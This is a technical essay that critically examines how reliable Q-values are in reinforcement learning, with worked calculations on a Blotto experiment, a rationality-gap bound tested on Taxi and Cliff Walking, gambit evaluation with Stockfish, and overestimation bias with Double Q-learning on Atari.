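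If a draw is worth 0, the true Q-value of 4-3-3 is 21/66, or about 0.32, and that of 5-5-0 is 5/66, or about 0.08. An agent that always plays 5-5-0 may be self-consistent, but it isn't optimal even in training, because it averages about 0.24 less per game than it would with 4-3-3.

### Why a million games left the estimates noisy

Even a million games don't guarantee accurate Q-values if the step size is constant. Each update gives the new reward the same weight, however many came before, so the estimate's precision can't improve beyond a certain limit. With a step size of 0.1, the latest reward makes up 10% of the estimate, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The last seven plays of an allocation account for just over half of its Q-value and the last 22 for about 90%.

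Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average and use it to monitor factory processes. The lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive its variance by adding up the squared weights. For a step size α and independent rewards, the long-run result is:

variance of the estimate = α / (2 − α) × variance of one reward

With α = 0.1, the factor is 0.1/1.9 = 1/19, so the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of 19 games, whether the agent has played the allocation 100 or 100,000 times.

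The reward varies a lot from game to game. For 4-3-3 it is 1 in half of games, −1 in 18% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.58. Dividing by 19 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.17 for the estimate. The same calculation gives 0.19 for 5-5-0, but only about 0.11 for 10-0-0, which never wins and so has a less variable reward. This may be one reason the bottom of the list is more accurate than the top. Another is that the differences there are larger, with 10-0-0 falling 0.27 below the next-worst type.

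By contrast, the difference between 4-3-3 and 5-5-0 is only 0.24, and one game can account for most of that, since an estimate is 0.2 higher just after a win than it would have been after a loss. If every move were random and the errors roughly normal, a given arrangement of 5-5-0 would have a higher estimate than a given arrangement of 4-3-3 about one time in six. The ranking also includes many allocations, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, a bias that a later section covers.

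The agent's choices make this worse for good allocations that have had bad luck. The agent plays whichever allocation has the highest estimate in about 80% of games, so it soon corrects an overestimate of that allocation. But if a good allocation loses a few games in a row and drops down the ranking, the agent plays it again only when a random move selects it, on average once every 330 games. Some of the best allocations are therefore likely to have low estimates at any given moment, including when training stops.

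An unlucky run could also have put (0, 8, 2) among the worst four. Its true value is about −0.20, and seven losses in a row would lower the estimate from there to −0.62, which is about where we'd expect the lowest of the six estimates for 9-1-0 to be.

This behaviour also occurs outside Blotto. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that Q-learning with a constant step size settles into a fixed distribution of values rather than a single value, at least in the version that updates every entry at once. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, ran Q-learning on a small example for 300,000 updates and plotted the last 5,000 estimates. These were still scattered around the true values, more widely for larger step sizes.

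However, noise probably doesn't fully explain Noel's list. It makes errors common, but better allocations are still more likely to rank near the top. By a rough calculation with independent errors, the nine arrangements of 5-5-0 and 6-4-0 should together take about one top-four place in every four training runs. In his run they took three. He may have been unlucky, or there may be a problem in the code or in how it matched Q-values to allocations.

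The paper gives only the order of the Q-values, so we can't tell whether (4, 0, 6) was ahead of (4, 3, 3) by 0.2 or by 0.001. The code is public, and a few more runs with the Q-values printed would probably settle the question.

### Averaging out the noise

The agent had more than enough data to find the right strategy. It moved at random in 20% of a million games, which gives 200,000 random moves, or about 3,000 for each allocation. A plain average of the rewards from those 3,000 plays would have a standard error of about 0.015, less than a tenth of the noise in the Q-values. The averages for 4-3-3 and 5-5-0 would then differ by about 12 times the standard error of their difference.

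Even then, a given arrangement of 4-4-2 would have about a 6% chance of being wrongly ranked above a given arrangement of 4-3-3, because their true values differ by only 0.03. This would hardly matter to someone reading the strategy, since both are nearly even splits over three fields.

Q-learning can produce a plain average if the designer sets the step size to 1/n on the nth play of an allocation. In games with more than one move, researchers usually let the step size shrink more slowly and then average the successive estimates, a technique called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. In *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026), for instance, the step size falls in proportion to t^(−β), where t is the number of updates and β is between 1/2 and 1. The steps stay large enough for the estimates to reach the right values from any starting point, and the averaging removes much of the remaining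 noise. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also describes averaging as a way to stabilise Q-learning's fluctuations.

An inspector who has a constant-step agent can still average copies of its Q-values saved late in training. The copies must be far enough apart for the agent to have replayed each allocation many times in between, or they will all contain the same errors. Zhang and Xie found that the average of their late estimates stopped improving before it reached the true values, because the constant step size gave the estimates a bias as well as noise. This bias can be especially large when two actions are tied for best. One source of it is error in the next state's estimates, which carries over into the update target. A game of Blotto has no next state, so that source is absent.

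### Exchanging the fields

We could have spotted a problem in the ranking without working out any values. The three fields are interchangeable and the random opponent treats them alike, so rearranging an allocation can't change its true Q-value. If (4, 0, 6) were the best allocation, the other five arrangements of 6-4-0 would be equally good and would fill the places below it. Instead, the top four come from three different types, and most arrangements of those types are missing.

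The same idea lets an inspector measure the noise directly. The six Q-values for the arrangements of 6-4-0 should be identical, so their spread shows how large the errors are. Averaging over the arrangements also reduces the error, by a factor of about 1.7 for types with three arrangements and 2.4 for types with six. This symmetry check can't detect an error that affects all the arrangements equally, but it takes very little work. A later section discusses such tests more generally.

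The violation is more obvious in Noel's second experiment, where the agent faced up to ten random opponents at once. Under the rules for several players, a field earns a point for whoever has the most coins there, and nobody gets the point if there is a tie. The players with the most points share a reward of 1, and the others share a reward of −1. Against ten opponents, the agent's Q-values gave this ranking:

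| Four highest | Four lowest |
|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 2) |
| (5, 0, 5) | (0, 5, 5) |
| (9, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 4) |
| (0, 10, 0) | (2, 5, 3) |

The allocations (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5) differ only in which field is empty, yet the first is in the top four and the second is in the bottom four, so at least one of their Q-values must be wrong.

It is almost certainly the one for (5, 0, 5). To win the first field with 5 coins, the agent needs all ten opponents to put 4 or fewer there, and the probability of that is (45/66)^10, or about 2%. It has the same chance on the third field, so it wins a field in only about 4% of games. With (10, 0, 0), it wins the first field unless an opponent also puts all 10 coins there, so its chance is (65/66)^10, or 86%. Even (6, 2, 2) wins a field more often than (5, 0, 5). All 45 allocations with at least 6 coins on one field should rank above both (5, 0, 5)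 and (0, 5, 5).

The constant step size can't explain an error this large. Losing carries a penalty of about 0.1, so the true value of (5, 0, 5) is slightly below zero, while (10, 0, 0) is worth at least 0.25. To raise the estimate for (5, 0, 5) to that level, the agent would need at least four wins in close succession, each with a probability of about 4%, even if it never shared the reward. A fault in the code or the output is more likely, which also casts some doubt on the two-player ranking.

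Noel's broader conclusion from this experiment is still correct. He says the best strategy changes from spreading the coins over two fields to putting nearly all of them on one, because a player facing ten opponents usually needs to be sure of winning a field. The first half of that comparison is wrong, but the second agrees with the probabilities above. He is also right to attribute the change to how the rules award wins and rewards.

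### A random opponent

The exact values apply only to an opponent who chooses all 66 allocations equally often. Against someone who expects an even split, (4, 3, 3) can be a poor choice. For example, (0, 5, 5) loses the first field to it but wins the other two. Sacrificing a field is therefore not always a mistake, so a person who knows the game well might find Noel's reading convincing.

Game theorists look for equilibria, in which each player chooses at random with certain probabilities and neither can do better by changing their own. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024) showed that in Blotto games with whole numbers of coins, any allocation that puts no more than twice the fair share on any field has a positive probability in some equilibrium. With 10 coins and 3 fields, the fair share is 3⅓, so the limit would be 6 coins. If their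 result carries over to a game of this size, all four allocations at the top of Noel's two-player list could be part of sound play against a thinking opponent.

But his agent never played such an opponent, so its Q-values contain no information about how to play against one. They estimate the average reward against random replies, and by that standard, sacrificing a field is worse than an even split. Even with a perfect Q-table from this training, the agent would choose an allocation that a person could learn to beat, which is a problem if the designer wanted it to play well against people.

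An exact check is also much harder in larger versions of the game. In *Reinforcement Learning for Game-Theoretic Resource Allocation on Graphs* (2025), two players compete over several steps for the nodes of a network, and the available actions change during play. An inspector can't easily list every reply, but could still look for interchangeable nodes and compare their Q-values.

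## Rationality measured as value lost per decision

In Noel's version of Blotto, an agent that always plays 5-5-0 averages about 0.24 less per game than it could. This difference measures how far its choice is from rational against this opponent, and it is easy to calculate because each game has only one move. Qian and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many moves and to agents used outside their training environment.

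### From one choice to a whole run

In the model, every run lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards are not discounted. Deployment can differ from training in where runs start and what each action leads to, so each environment has its own optimal Q-values, Q*_train and Q*_dep.

An action is perfectly rational, by this standard of optimality in deployment, if it has the highest Q*_dep in the current state. The value loss of an action is what the agent gives up by taking it once and playing optimally afterwards:

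loss(s, a) = Q*_dep(s, a°) − Q*_dep(s, a)

Here a° is the perfectly rational action. At the sixth cell beside the cliff, going right is worth −7, going up −9 and stepping off the edge −113, so their losses are 0, 2 and 106.

To judge a policy π rather than a single action, Qian and colleagues add up the losses over a run and average over the runs the agent would have in deployment. They call the result the expected rational value risk:

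R(π) = Σ_h E[ Q*_dep(s_h, a°_h) − Q*_dep(s_h, a_h) ]

The sum goes from step 1 to step H. A designer usually can't calculate it before deployment, so there is also an empirical version for training:

R̂(π) = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_h [ Q*_train(s_h^t, a°_h) − Q*_train(s_h^t, a_h) ]

T is the number of training episodes, s_h^t is the state the agent reached at step h of episode t, and a_h is the action that π would take there. The rational risk gap, |R(π) − R̂(π)|, measures how far the risk calculated from the training episodes is from the risk in deployment.

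Qian and colleagues call this a "local and immediate" view of rationality because it judges each move separately. The standard for each move is still long-term, because Q* includes all later rewards.

### The same number as lost return

The expected risk turns out to be a familiar quantity. Let V*(s) be the best average return available from state s. The perfectly rational action is worth V*(s_h), and the action the agent takes is worth its reward plus, on average, V*(s_{h+1}). The average loss at step h is therefore the average of

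V*(s_h) − r_h − V*(s_{h+1})

When we add these up over a run, the V* that one step subtracts is the V* that the next step adds. Everything cancels except the first V* and the rewards, because nothing is left to earn after the last step:

R(π) = E[ V*(s_1) ] − E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H ]

The first term is the average return of an optimal agent and the second is the agent's own average return, so the expected risk is the ordinary shortfall from the optimal return. For a fixed policy in deployment, this equals regret, the reward an agent misses by acting suboptimally, although Qian and colleagues contrast their work with research on regret.

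The cliff grid gives a quick check. Suppose an agent walks to the sixth edge cell, steps off the cliff, returns to the start and then follows the shortest route. Its return is −6 − 100 − 13 = −119, which is 106 below the optimal −13. Its only mistake was the step off the cliff, and that step's value loss is also 106.

It follows that R(π) can't exceed H when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no agent can fall more than H short of the optimal return. We can also estimate the total loss without Q-values by running the agent, averaging its returns and subtracting that average from the optimal return, if that is known. Q-values also show where the loss occurs. An agent can lose 106 points through one fall or through 53 small detours, and only the losses at individual steps distinguish the two.

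The empirical risk doesn't simplify in this way. Its states come from the policies the agent had during training, but its actions come from π, so one step's action does not lead to the next step's state. For example, suppose continuing earns 1 per step and quitting earns nothing from then on. If the agent always continued during training but π always quits, the empirical risk adds up the loss from quitting at every step. With H = 200, the total is 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100, although π can lose only 200 in an actual run.

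### What the bound contains

Qian and colleagues trace the gap to two sources. The extrinsic part is the change in average optimal values between training and deployment. The intrinsic part is the difference within the training environment between the true average value and the average over the states the agent visited. Each risk compares the values of perfectly rational actions with the values of the agent's actions, and both sets of values can shift, so the gap is at most twice the sum of the two parts.

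Their main theorem puts a limit on each part. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than the sum of these five terms:

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 · L_s · H · W₁(starts) | different starting states in deployment |
| 2 · H² · L_s · (L_p + 1) · W₁(transitions) | different results of the same actions |
| 2 · L_Π · H · √(2 ln N) | changes in the agent's policy during training, with N actions to choose from |
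| 4 · Σ_h C_h | flexibility of the set of possible value functions |
| 6 · H² · √( ln(4H/δ) / 2T ) | chance variation in T training episodes |

The first two terms limit the extrinsic part. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we'd have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that on the cliff grid, training replaces 10% of moves with random ones and deployment doesn't. An agent that goes right from the sixth edge cell always reaches the seventh in deployment. In training, it has a 2.5% chance each of going up, left or off the cliff, which would leave it 2, 2 or 7 cells from the seventh, respectively. W₁ is therefore 0.025 × (2 + 2 + 7) = 0.275 cells.

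The constants convert such distances into value. L_s is the largest change in value per unit of distance between states, and L_p measures how much a difference in transitions adds to the difference in the agent's position at each step. L_Π measures how much average values change when the policy changes.

C_h, the empirical Rademacher complexity, measures how well the value functions can fit random noise. We label each visited state +1 or −1 by coin toss and find the value function that best matches the labels. If some function always matches them well, the set of functions is so flexible that we can infer little about other states from an average over the visited ones.

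The theorem is useful for identifying what helps, such as more training episodes and smaller shifts, but its numbers are too large to guarantee anything in practice. Taxi, one of the test environments, usually has a limit of 200 steps. With 5,000 training episodes and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 6 × 200² × √(9.68 / 10,000), or about 7,470, but the deployment risk can't exceed 200. Reducing this term to 200 would take about 7 million episodes. The gap can be larger than 200 only if the training risk is higher than the deployment risk, which is not the case a designer worries about.

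The second term, for different transitions, can be much larger still. The theorem covers every possible policy, including one that steps off the cliff at the sixth edge cell (worth −113) and goes right at the seventh (worth −6), so L_s is at least 107. Even if L_p were zero, the term would be at least 2 × 200² × 107 × 0.275, or about 2.4 million points, while the worst possible agent loses less than 20,000 in 200 steps.

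Two of the assumptions don't fit the way agents normally learn. The proof treats training episodes as independent, although an agent learns its policy for each episode from the earlier ones. It also assumes that the policy barely changes between episodes, which an almost greedy agent violates whenever its greedy action changes. The second assumption is unnecessary, because the paper's measure of distance between policies can't exceed 1, while √(2 ln N) is more than 1 for any choice between two or more actions. The third term could therefore be 2 · L_Π · H without that assumption.

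The extrinsic part can also be large when the agent's rationality hasn't changed. Suppose that, on the cliff grid, deployment runs start in the cell above the goal. The best return from the start then changes from −13 to −1. An agent with the optimal policy makes no mistakes in either environment, so its gap is zero, but the extrinsic part is at least 12.

If the reward in deployment differs from the training reward by at most φ per step, the theorem adds H(H + 1)φ to the limit. For φ = 0.01 and H = 200, this adds 402. The shortfall formula gives a change of at most 4, because changing each reward by 0.01 over 200 steps changes any policy's return by at most 2, and the shortfall is the difference between two policies' returns.

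### The experiments on Taxi and Cliff Walking

The theory led Qian and colleagues to recommend more varied training environments and certain ways of restraining the network. They tested both recommendations with DQN agents in two small environments, Cliff Walking and Taxi. In Taxi, which has 500 states and six actions, the agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another.

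During training, but not in deployment, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. The main comparisons used 10% random actions. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and each setting had five runs with different random seeds.

One method of restraint was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large network weights to the training objective. The table gives the average gap for each strength of the penalty, with the spread over the runs:

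| L2 strength | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking | Reward in Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 |
| 0.001 | 15.07 ± 5.71 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 |
| 0.0001 | 17.24 ± 5.66 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 |
| 0.00001 | 26.95 ± 25.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 |
| 0.000001 | 19.31 ± 6.79 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 |
| 0.0000001 | 16.16 ± 5.55 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 |

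The strongest penalty had the smallest gap in both environments. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the improvement in Cliff Walking is about four times its standard error, which is reasonably convincing. The improvement in Taxi is only about twice its standard error and could be chance with so few runs.

The other rows don't show a clear effect of penalty strength. A penalty of 0.000001 left the Cliff Walking gap unchanged, but one ten times weaker reduced it to 162.72. In Taxi, the weakest penalty did almost as well as the strongest. If the penalty worked by limiting complexity, weaker penalties should have less effect. Qian and colleagues did not report the complexity C_h. C_h concerns the optimal values of the actions that possible policies take, so a penalty on the network's weights can affect it only indirectly.

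Two other restraints, layer normalisation and weight normalisation, also reduced the gap. Layer normalisation did so more clearly in Taxi, and weight normalisation in Cliff Walking. Domain randomisation, which varies the environment during training, reduced the gap too. In a separate test, Qian and colleagues raised the share of random actions in training from 0% to 70%, and the gap grew as the training and deployment environments became less alike.

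The experiments tested only the easier direction of change, from a noisy environment to a predictable one. Designers who train agents in a simulator usually have to worry about the reverse.

The shift in the best route can't explain gaps of 150 or more on the cliff grid, because the detour that is best in training loses only 2 or 4 points in deployment. The rest must come from ordinary mistakes, or from the way the empirical risk evaluates states from earlier in training.

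### A small gap with a large risk

An agent can be irrational and still have no gap. Suppose neither environment has random moves, and an agent in the start cell of the cliff grid moves into the left-hand wall for all 200 steps. Its return is −200 instead of the optimal −13, so its risk is 187. It makes the same mistakes in training, so its risk there is also 187 and the gap is zero.

Qian and colleagues saw a milder version of this. In one set of Cliff Walking experiments, the gap was small early in training because the agents kept falling off the cliff, which ended their runs quickly and left few decisions to score. The gap grew once they avoided the cliff but couldn't find the goal, so someone judging by the gap alone would have preferred the agents that fell. It shrank again when the agents learned to reach the goal.

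The gap also doesn't follow the reward closely. With a penalty of 0.000001, the average reward in Cliff Walking rose from about −96 to −42, while the gap stayed at 207. Qian and colleagues report correlations between gap and reward of −0.32 to −0.56. They describe these as strongly negative, but correlations of that size account for about 10% to 31% of the variation.

If the rewards in the table are deployment returns, the deployment risk would be about 30, because a reward of −43 is 30 below the optimum. A gap of 150 would then require a training risk of about 180. The agents would have been considerably more rational in deployment than in training, so the large gap would be a good result. Reporting the deployment risk along with the gap would be more informative than reporting the gap alone.

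Qian and colleagues' published code includes a second version of the deployment risk, which scores the agent's choices in the states an optimal policy would visit. This version does not measure the agent's shortfall, because the agent may never reach those states. Its results are hard to interpret because, in the appendix, Qian and colleagues describe the correlation between this gap and the environment shift as negative, the opposite of the main finding, yet call the results consistent. This may be a wording error.

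### Whose Q-values?

The experiments used optimal Q-values (Q*) calculated exactly by backward induction, which is possible because Taxi and Cliff Walking are small, rather than Q-values from the agents' networks. The program starts at the last step, where an action is worth only its immediate reward, and works back one step at a time, using the values it has just calculated. The experiments therefore support using Q* to judge behaviour, but they provide no evidence that a network's own Q-values can be used this way. Someone who can calculate Q* already has an optimal policy and so has little need for a trained agent.

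For larger problems, Qian and colleagues propose a "rational value metric", which replaces Q* with the agent's learned Q-values:

R̂_ALG(π) = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_h [ max_a Q̂(s_h^t, a) − Q̂(s_h^t, a_h) ]

A greedy agent's self-measured loss is always zero, because it chooses the action with the highest Q̂, which makes the two terms in the brackets equal. A zero can therefore be weak evidence that the agent chose well. When the warehouse robot chose the near box after its first trip to the bay, its self-measured loss was 0, but its true loss was 9 − 6 = 3.

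The DQN agents in the experiments would also have scored almost exactly zero. They chose actions with a softmax rule, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability. Its temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them. At their temperature of 10⁻⁷, the agents would almost never choose an action whose Q-value was even 0.01 below the best.

The theorem for this metric includes an extra term, 2Hε, to account for the lost information, where ε is the largest error in Q̂ for any action in any state. If the metric is zero, what we can conclude about the agent's rationality depends entirely on ε, which is assumed rather than measured. With a horizon H of 200 and an ε of 0.5, the extra term is 200, the largest possible shortfall.

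The value lost per decision can be above zero if the agent explores at random or has a separate actor. It then measures how far the agent's choices depart from its own Q-values, in units of expected reward. An inspector could also use the final Q-values to score an earlier copy of the agent, but this assumes the final estimates are better, which was not always true in the Racetrack study by Groß and colleagues.

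A language model's loss can be positive even when it scores its own answers, because a model that samples its answers doesn't always give the one it would rate highest. Qian and He, in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, had models produce up to 64 answers to each question. A judge, either the model itself or a different model, compared each answer with a reference answer. The loss is the best answer's score minus the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

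Using a different model as the judge could raise or lower the measured loss. On AlpacaEval, a set of conversational tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's loss was 0.009 by its own judgement and 0.062 by another model's. Llama-3.1-8B's loss was 0.309 by its own judgement and 0.207 by another model's. We therefore can't assume that a self-measured loss is a lower limit.

A low loss didn't always mean good answers. On the competition problems in MathArena, Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller loss than Qwen2.5-72B (0.114 compared with 0.317), but it answered fewer problems correctly on average (0.3% compared with 18.3%). Llama seldom produced a correct answer in any of its attempts, so it lost little value by picking the wrong one.

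### Chess gambits and an outside judge

Using a separate evaluator avoids having an agent judge its own choices. In *Gambits*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) used the chess program Stockfish 14.1 to judge human openings. In a gambit, a player offers material, usually a pawn, in return for faster development and attacking chances. Opponents can often refute it, but only by playing accurately.

Stockfish evaluates a position in pawns, and Maharaj and colleagues treat its evaluation of a move as a Q-value. They convert an advantage of c pawns into a probability of winning:

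P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−c/4))

The value loss above can also be used to test a gambit, by subtracting the gambit's Q-value from that of the best available move. The Stafford Gambit, an opening for Black, lowers Black's evaluation from −0.57 to −2.56, a loss of about two pawns. Black's winning chances fall from 42% to 19%.

Ten of the 11 openings ranked in the paper had negative Q-values. The exception was the Queen's Gambit, at +0.39, in which White easily regains the pawn. The paper concludes that gambits violate the Bellman equation for optimal play and are therefore irrational against a perfect opponent.

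The right test of whether a move is irrational is to compare its value with the best move's. A negative value alone isn't enough, because the best move in a bad position also has a negative value. Black starts slightly behind, so even a perfect opening for Black would be negative on this scale. The paper's description of a gambit as a "sure loss" against optimal play is also too strong for the milder gambits. Its own formula gives the Evans Gambit, valued at −0.25, a 46% chance of winning.

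Stockfish's values assume that the opponent replies perfectly, but people don't. Maharaj and colleagues therefore looked up how often players chose each reply in a database of about 2 million expert games. They examined nine positions, with five replies in each. Weighting the winning chances by how often experts chose each reply gives a different picture, as in these five positions:

| Position | Before the gambit | After the best reply | Average over the listed replies |
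|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford, first | 42% | 19% | 29% |
| Stafford, second | 42% | 19% | 44% |
| Halloween, first | 52% | 20% | 43% |
| Smith-Morra, second | 55% | 50% | 71% |
| Danish, second | 56% | 47% | 49% |

In the second Stafford position, experts found the best reply only 20% of the time, and the player offering the gambit ends up slightly better off than before. In the Danish position, 92% of experts found the best reply, and the gambit still loses value. The Smith-Morra result looks best, but its reply frequencies, one of 50% and four of 12%, could come from as few as eight games.

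The average chance of winning after the gambits is about 47%, not the 9.38% "weighted win probability" that the paper gives as support for the view that gambits are irrational. The 9.38% is the average of 45 products, each of them one reply's frequency times the winning chance after it. A player's chance of winning from a position is the sum of its five products, so the products should be added up for each position before averaging. The average before the gambits was 52%, so against these experts the gambits lowered the chance of winning by roughly five percentage points, or slightly less if we allow for replies the tables leave out.

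The evaluator also makes errors. The paper gives a value of −0.86 for the first Halloween position, but −2.43 for the position after one of the opponent's replies. These values can't both be right, because a position can't be worth more to the player than the position after any of the opponent's possible replies.

Maharaj and colleagues attribute the popularity of gambits to a taste for skewed bets, in which a player accepts probable losses for the chance of a quick win. Some players may have this taste, but it isn't needed to explain the data. A player who cares only about the probability of winning should choose a gambit whenever opponents make enough mistakes against it, and Maharaj and colleagues themselves expect gambits to do better against weaker players.

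To decide whether a gambit is rational, we'd need to evaluate both it and the best ordinary move against the same opponents. The averages in the table include what the gambit gains from human mistakes, while the values before the gambit assume perfect play from both sides. Experts also make mistakes against ordinary moves, so the comparison somewhat favors gambits. Stockfish's value loss assumes perfect replies to both moves, so it overstates how much a gambit loses against human opponents.

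## How far the size and order of Q-values can be trusted

A value loss calculated from an agent's own Q-values is only as reliable as those Q-values. An inspector needs Q-values of the right size to forecast the agent's reward, but only the right order within each state to judge which action is best. Q-learning tends to get the size wrong, which may or may not change the order.

### Why the estimates come out too high

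The target in Q-learning includes the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Suppose there are two such actions, both worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Neither estimate is biased, but the higher of the two averages 0.56, because it is below 0 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten such actions the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick it averages 1.82.

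The bias is large only if the actions are close in value. If the second action's true value is −3, its estimate seldom exceeds the first action's, and the maximum of the two estimates is too high by less than 0.01 on average.

The highest Q-value can be too high even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver considered m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that add up to zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also fitted a separate curve for each of ten equally good actions, using the exact values at a few sampled states. The curves were wrong in different places, so the highest of them was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched every sample but overestimated more between samples.

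Bootstrapping, which uses one estimate as the target for another, passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose every state has two equally good actions and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that each maximum adds about 0.056. An estimate then includes γ times the excess from the next state, γ² times that from the state after, and so on. In a task that never ends, the total is 0.056 × γ/(1 − γ), or about 5.6 with γ = 0.99, which is 56 times the standard deviation of the original errors.

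### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

The maximum is biased because the same lucky error that makes an action look best also inflates its value. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two sets of Q-values on different experiences. One set picks the next action and the other supplies its value:

target for Q̂₁ = r + γ · Q̂₂(s′, argmax_a′ Q̂₁(s′, a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. The two sets swap roles when the agent updates Q̂₂. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the error in Q̂₂ is unrelated to the choice of action using Q̂₁, and the bias disappears in the example with equally good actions.

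This method underestimates when the actions differ in value. For two actions worth 0 and −1, with the same standard normal errors as before, the ordinary maximum is too high by 0.20 on average. With two sets of estimates, the worse action has the higher estimate in the first set 24% of the time. The second set's estimate of the selected action therefore averages −0.24, which is too low by 0.24, a slightly larger error than the ordinary maximum's.

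Double DQN, the version of double Q-learning that van Hasselt and colleagues built for neural networks, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. A DQN already keeps this copy, called the target network, to stop its targets from changing at every update. Double DQN therefore doesn't have to train a second network and adds almost no computation, but the two networks share most of their errors.

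### Comparing forecasts with returns

To find out how far Q-values are off, researchers let the agent play and compare its predictions with the discounted returns it goes on to collect. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, average both over every step of every completed episode and subtract:

overestimation = average Q̂(s, a) − average discounted return from (s, a)

This is simple, but there are several ways to get a misleading answer.

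The size of Q-values has to be judged against the rewards the agent trained on. Atari agents usually learn from clipped rewards, so a hit worth 200 points on the screen counts as 1. Someone who compares Q-values with the game score will wrongly think that the agent grossly underestimates its future rewards.

Episodes that stop at a time limit are another problem, because the agent can't foresee the limit. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, stopped games after 4,500 steps and found that Q-values near the end were well above the returns. Nagarajan and colleagues allow 27,000 steps and add the network's own value estimate for the state at the cutoff to the return. This is slightly circular, but with γ = 0.99 a reward 530 steps away counts for less than 0.5% of its value, so the added estimate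 matters only in the last 2% of a 27,000-step episode, compared with about the last 12% of a 4,500-step game.

Random moves during the check lower the returns, as they did on the cliff grid. In SZ-Tetris, a version of Tetris with only the two zigzag pieces, Elfwing and colleagues' best agent averaged 332 points without random moves, but only 260 when it moved at random on 0.1% of steps, which is less than once per game. Random moves affect discounted returns less than whole-game scores, since most steps have no random move within the next hundred or so. However, an agent that never moves at random can get stuck. In Breakout, the player must press a button to launch each ball, and a greedy agent that prefers another action at that moment can wait until time runs out. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore keep 0.1% random moves.

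The choice of test episodes can also make Q-values look biased. In SZ-Tetris, Elfwing and colleagues' agent gave estimates that were too high in short games and too low in long ones, as we should expect if they were accurate for the average game. A test that discards the unfinished game when time runs out tends to exclude long games, so the agent will seem to overestimate slightly.

Finally, the estimates and the returns have to come from the same policy. Some published plots compare estimates from throughout training with the returns of the finished agent. That comparison is fair only at the end of training, because the earlier estimates were for different policies.

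Even a careful check can miss errors, because the formula averages over states and an estimate that is 10 too high can cancel one that is 10 too low. The formula also covers only the actions the agent took, so it provides almost no information about the rejected actions, which an inspector needs to judge the order of the Q-values.

### Results on Atari and elsewhere

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the original DQN overestimated Q-values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores dropped as the estimates rose sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns. Its median score was 114.7% of a human tester's, compared with 93.5% for DQN.

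Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games in the table of raw scores, including Centipede, where its score was half of DQN's. DQN also learned to play Pong optimally while slightly overestimating Q-values.

Double DQN reduced the problem but didn't solve it. When Nagarajan and colleagues tested it on 57 games, it still overestimated in every one except Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained two sets of Q-values properly, each with its own targets and batches of experience, and varied how much of the network the two sets shared:

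| Version | What the two sets share | Aggregate score relative to Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Double Q-learning | all layers except the last | +31% | less overestimation in 42 of 57 games |
| Double-MLP version | the image-processing layers | +32% | lower still, often an underestimate |
| Double-network version | nothing | +23% | lowest, often an underestimate |

Less biased Q-values evidently don't guarantee better choices. The estimates fell as the two sets became more independent, as the theory predicts, but the most independent version had the smallest gain in score. Giving each set its own store of experiences brought the first version's bias closer to zero, but that version then played slightly worse.

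Values and returns sometimes agree well. Sabatelli, Louppe and colleagues (2019) compared them on Pong and Enduro in *Approximating two value functions instead of one*. On Enduro, DQN's estimates kept rising further above the returns, while the estimates of DQV, which takes its targets from a separate state-value network, stayed close. They also report that Double DQN fully corrected the bias, which conflicts with the later result on 57 games. However, the training settings differed, and a small overestimate is hard to see on a plot scaled to fit DQN's errors.

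Elfwing and colleagues avoided the maximum by using a form of SARSA. In one full-length game each of Asterix and Asteroids, the Q-values followed the returns closely, with average absolute differences of 1.05 and 1.28, or roughly one clipped reward. Asterix is one of the games in which DQN's estimates exploded, so the game itself does not prevent accurate estimates. However, both examples come from the best agents, in games that they survived to the time limit.

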